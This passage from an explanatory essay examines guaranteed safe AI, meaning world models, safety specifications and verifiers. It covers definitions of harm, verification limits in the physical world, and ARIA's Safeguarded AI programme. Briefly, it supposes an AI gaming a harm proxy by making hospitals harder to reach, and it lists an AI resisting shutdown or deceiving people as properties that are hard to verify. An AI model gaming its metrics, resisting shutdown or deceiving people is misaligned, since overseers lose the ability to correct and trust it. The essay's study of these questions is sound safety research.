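- A safety specification gives the AI a score between 0 and 1 relative to that model, such as the probability that it ever injures someone.
- A verifier computes or bounds the score, and the AI qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some odds are unknown. For a fair coin, it would return one distribution, with heads at 50%. For a coin of unknown bias, it would return every distribution from 0% to 100% heads, and a bound would have to hold for all of them. The model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should over-approximate those effects where feasible.

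Dalrymple and colleagues use the word "guarantee" broadly. It covers formal proofs and proven upper limits on the probability of a violation, but also estimates that approach the right answer only as computing time grows. Such an estimate may still be too low when the computation stops, so a verifier that relied on it could miss a violation.

Their appendix offers a candidate definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, which represents what would normally happen. An action does harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one.

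Suppose the default for a patient with an infection is 0.8, and an AI prescribes a drug that leaves the patient at 0.3. The prescription did harm if the patient would have reached 0.8 without the drug, but not if the patient would have ended up at 0.3 whatever the AI did.

Whether an AI did harm can depend on the choice of default. Suppose the AI stays silent and the patient ends up at 0.3, when a prescription would have led to 0.9. The silence did harm if the default is 0.8, the usual result with treatment, but not if it is 0.3, the usual result without treatment. A checker can apply either default but can't determine which one is right. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that filling it in for a complex world would be very hard.

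Under the definition, whether an action is harmful also depends on its outcome. A vaccine that saves thousands of lives may cause a severe reaction in one person who would otherwise have stayed well. Recommending it would then count as harming that person, so an AI that must never do harm could not recommend any vaccine. A usable specification has to limit the probability of harm instead, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the limit through collective deliberation.

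*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives another reason not to judge by outcomes. Suppose an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction later emerges. The same work could now help someone do harm, but no world model written beforehand could have included that pathogen. The paper favors the standard in negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Guaranteed safe AI could adopt this standard, with the world model as the record of what people knew.

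A rough definition of harm might be good enough for software that doesn't pursue goals. It is riskier for an AI that searches for ways to score well, because a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once the AI optimises for it. If hospital admissions were used to measure injuries, an AI could improve its score by making hospitals harder to reach.

### When any answer might lead to harm

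A static analyser stays sound by allowing for more behaviour than a program has. A checker that models the physical world this way soon produces false alarms, even in simple settings. Suppose a neighbouring car can speed up or slow down by at most 4 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, it must be within 2 centimetres of where it would have been at constant speed. After five seconds, it could be 50 metres ahead or behind. A checker that had to approve a five-second plan would treat 100 metres of road as possibly occupied and reject most plans in ordinary traffic.

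People are much harder to predict than cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that the world model could instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier would then have to show that the AI is safe for every behaviour in the set.

Suppose an AI can answer a question with "yes" or "no" or stay silent. If the checker's model allows people to do anything, it includes someone who will crash a car after reading "yes" and someone who will crash after reading "no", so a sound checker must reject both answers. Counting only the crashes that silence would have avoided doesn't help, because in the model the same person might have driven safely if the AI had stayed silent. The checker can therefore approve only silence. If the specification also counts deaths that a warning would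 have prevented, the checker must reject silence too.

Longer answers don't change this. For any text the AI might produce, a model that puts no limits on how people behave includes a person who does harm after reading it. To let the AI say anything at all, designers have to rule some of these people out. Each exclusion is an assumption that the checker can't test, like the four seconds that Boeing's engineers allowed for pilots to respond.

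The Astrée team could remove false alarms without adding assumptions, because the program's text determined what the program would do and the team only had to describe that behavior more precisely. No such text exists for a person, so a more precise description of people has to come from evidence about them, which may be wrong or out of date.

Probabilities make the choice less stark. Suppose designers can show only that a reply's probability of leading to serious harm is at most one in a million. If the permitted limit is one in a billion, the checker refuses the reply, even if the true probability is one in a trillion. If the limit is one in a million, the checker accepts it, but an AI that sends a billion such replies a day could then cause up to a thousand serious harms a day on average without violating its specification.

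Errors in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one decision per second and ε at one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 92% after a day. They suggest approving an AI for a limited time and checking it again before it continues, which also shortens the period the model has to cover.

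### Can proofs reach the physical world?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. They proposed replacing neural networks, or at least the important ones, with ordinary programs that engineers can verify. AI tools would write these programs or extract them from trained networks.

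In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The specification was also unusually easy, because mathematicians defined addition long ago.

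Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to extend down to the hardware, with larger systems built from verified sensors, memory and processors. AI could search for the proofs, and people would need to understand only a short checking program and the statement it checks. In the talk, Tegmark also proposes banning general AI that lacks a quantitative safety bound, much as the law bans selling drugs without one. Drug companies get their evidence from trials on samples of patients, so the comparison supports statistical bounds better than it supports proofs.

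Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs cover symbols and not physical objects. NASA used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out failures caused by bugs, but it did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

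Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data needed to start such a simulation. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

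One commenter on the essay objected that the proposals are narrower than this, citing a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues list that example, but they also describe an AI that would bound the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and Dickson criticises that version.

Dickson asks for more precision than a sound checker needs. The guard that keeps a car from hitting an obstacle uses one number for the brakes and doesn't simulate the rubber in the tyres. A synthesiser could refuse every sequence that resembles a known pathogen without a model of the human body. But if nobody can bound what an unfamiliar sequence might do, a sound checker has to refuse it, which would stop much legitimate research.

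Dickson also points out that a proof describes a design, so someone still has to establish that the actual machine matches it. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system answering them is the one in the proof. Dickson expects such proofs to require continuous physical inspection. Hardware that erases its secret keys when tampered with, another of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, would help with part of this problem.

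*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that the guarantees in guaranteed safe AI hold only relative to the world model, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open, changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

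They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. They conclude that if such an AI is possible, so is the model. But a checker needs a model that covers every action it approves, while an attacker needs one that is good enough for a single plan to work. The AI's own model might also be in a form that people can't read or audit.

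*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also objects that proofs about separate AIs may not add up to a proof about all of them together. Two robots can each obey a 60-kilogram weight limit and still break a bridge that holds 100 kilograms. Designers can fix this example by specifying a limit on the total load, but they can do the same for other groups of AIs only if they know which total matters. Some properties don't have this problem. If no component can write outside its own memory, that remains true when more such components are added.

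In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one approach among several but argues that many papers substantially overclaim.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple led the programme at first. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

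The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. The plan's £18 million went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids.

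Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, sets out its new aims in the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before and wants to make society more resilient to AI instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not to a failure to model the physical world. The changes are therefore weak evidence against the original idea, but the programme will also test that idea less than first planned. Some of the earlier work continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams developing languages in which people and AI systems can formally model and "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system, and existing projects on physical systems will be completed.

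The cancelled funding is also relevant to a disagreement between Dickson and the optimists. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but not to help much with modelling and specification until it was superhuman. ARIA's experience supports the first half. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people examine a specification by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

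### From memory isolation to deception

The properties someone might want to prove about an AI system differ greatly in how fully they have been specified. This table lists some of them, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Property | What the specification must describe | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| A component never writes outside its own memory | Memory addresses and the processor | A complete specification, with proofs for real systems |
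| An agent takes only approved actions | Calls to tools and the network | A complete specification, once someone writes the list |
| Translated code behaves like the original | The inputs and results of both programs | Complete for simple programs, harder when the two have different structures |
| A DNA synthesiser never makes a listed pathogen | Sequences, and what counts as a match | Feasible to write, but doesn't cover new pathogens |
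| A car never hits an obstacle | Positions, speeds, brakes and the road | Complete relative to a simplified model |
| An AI never resists shutdown | Everything the AI might do to prevent it | Precise for a hardware switch; otherwise only in simplified models |
| An AI's advice rarely causes harm | Outcomes, causes and a default for comparison | A candidate definition, with no agreed values or world model |
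| An AI never deceives anyone | What the AI believes and what its reader will conclude | No agreed formal statement |

In the first three rows, the bad event happens inside a computer, where a checker has access to everything relevant. The car's specification depends on the physical world, but only on a few measurable quantities. It also doesn't have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can define that formally, so nobody can fully specify the network that recognises pedestrians. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, designers can still specify that the whole car must not hit anyone.

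A security proof for an AI agent's own software may not cover the harm the agent does to other software. To prove that attackers can't take over a program, a checker needs that program's text and has to consider every input. To prove that the program never damages any other computer, the checker would need to know how all those computers respond, including any flaws nobody has found yet. Designers can limit which computers an agent can reach, which moves the problem back to the second row.

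Deception is hard to specify because it depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and on what the listener comes to believe. A false statement may be an honest mistake, and true information can mislead, as in Dickson's example of a genuine photograph presented out of context. To prove that an AI never asserts what it believes to be false, a checker would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network's weights and activations. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this difficult for systems whose workings nobody understands. Even such a proof would not rule out true statements meant to mislead.

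For mathematical claims, designers can avoid having to find out what the AI believes by requiring it to supply a formal proof. Someone still has to read the formal statement and check that it means the same as the AI's explanation in English.
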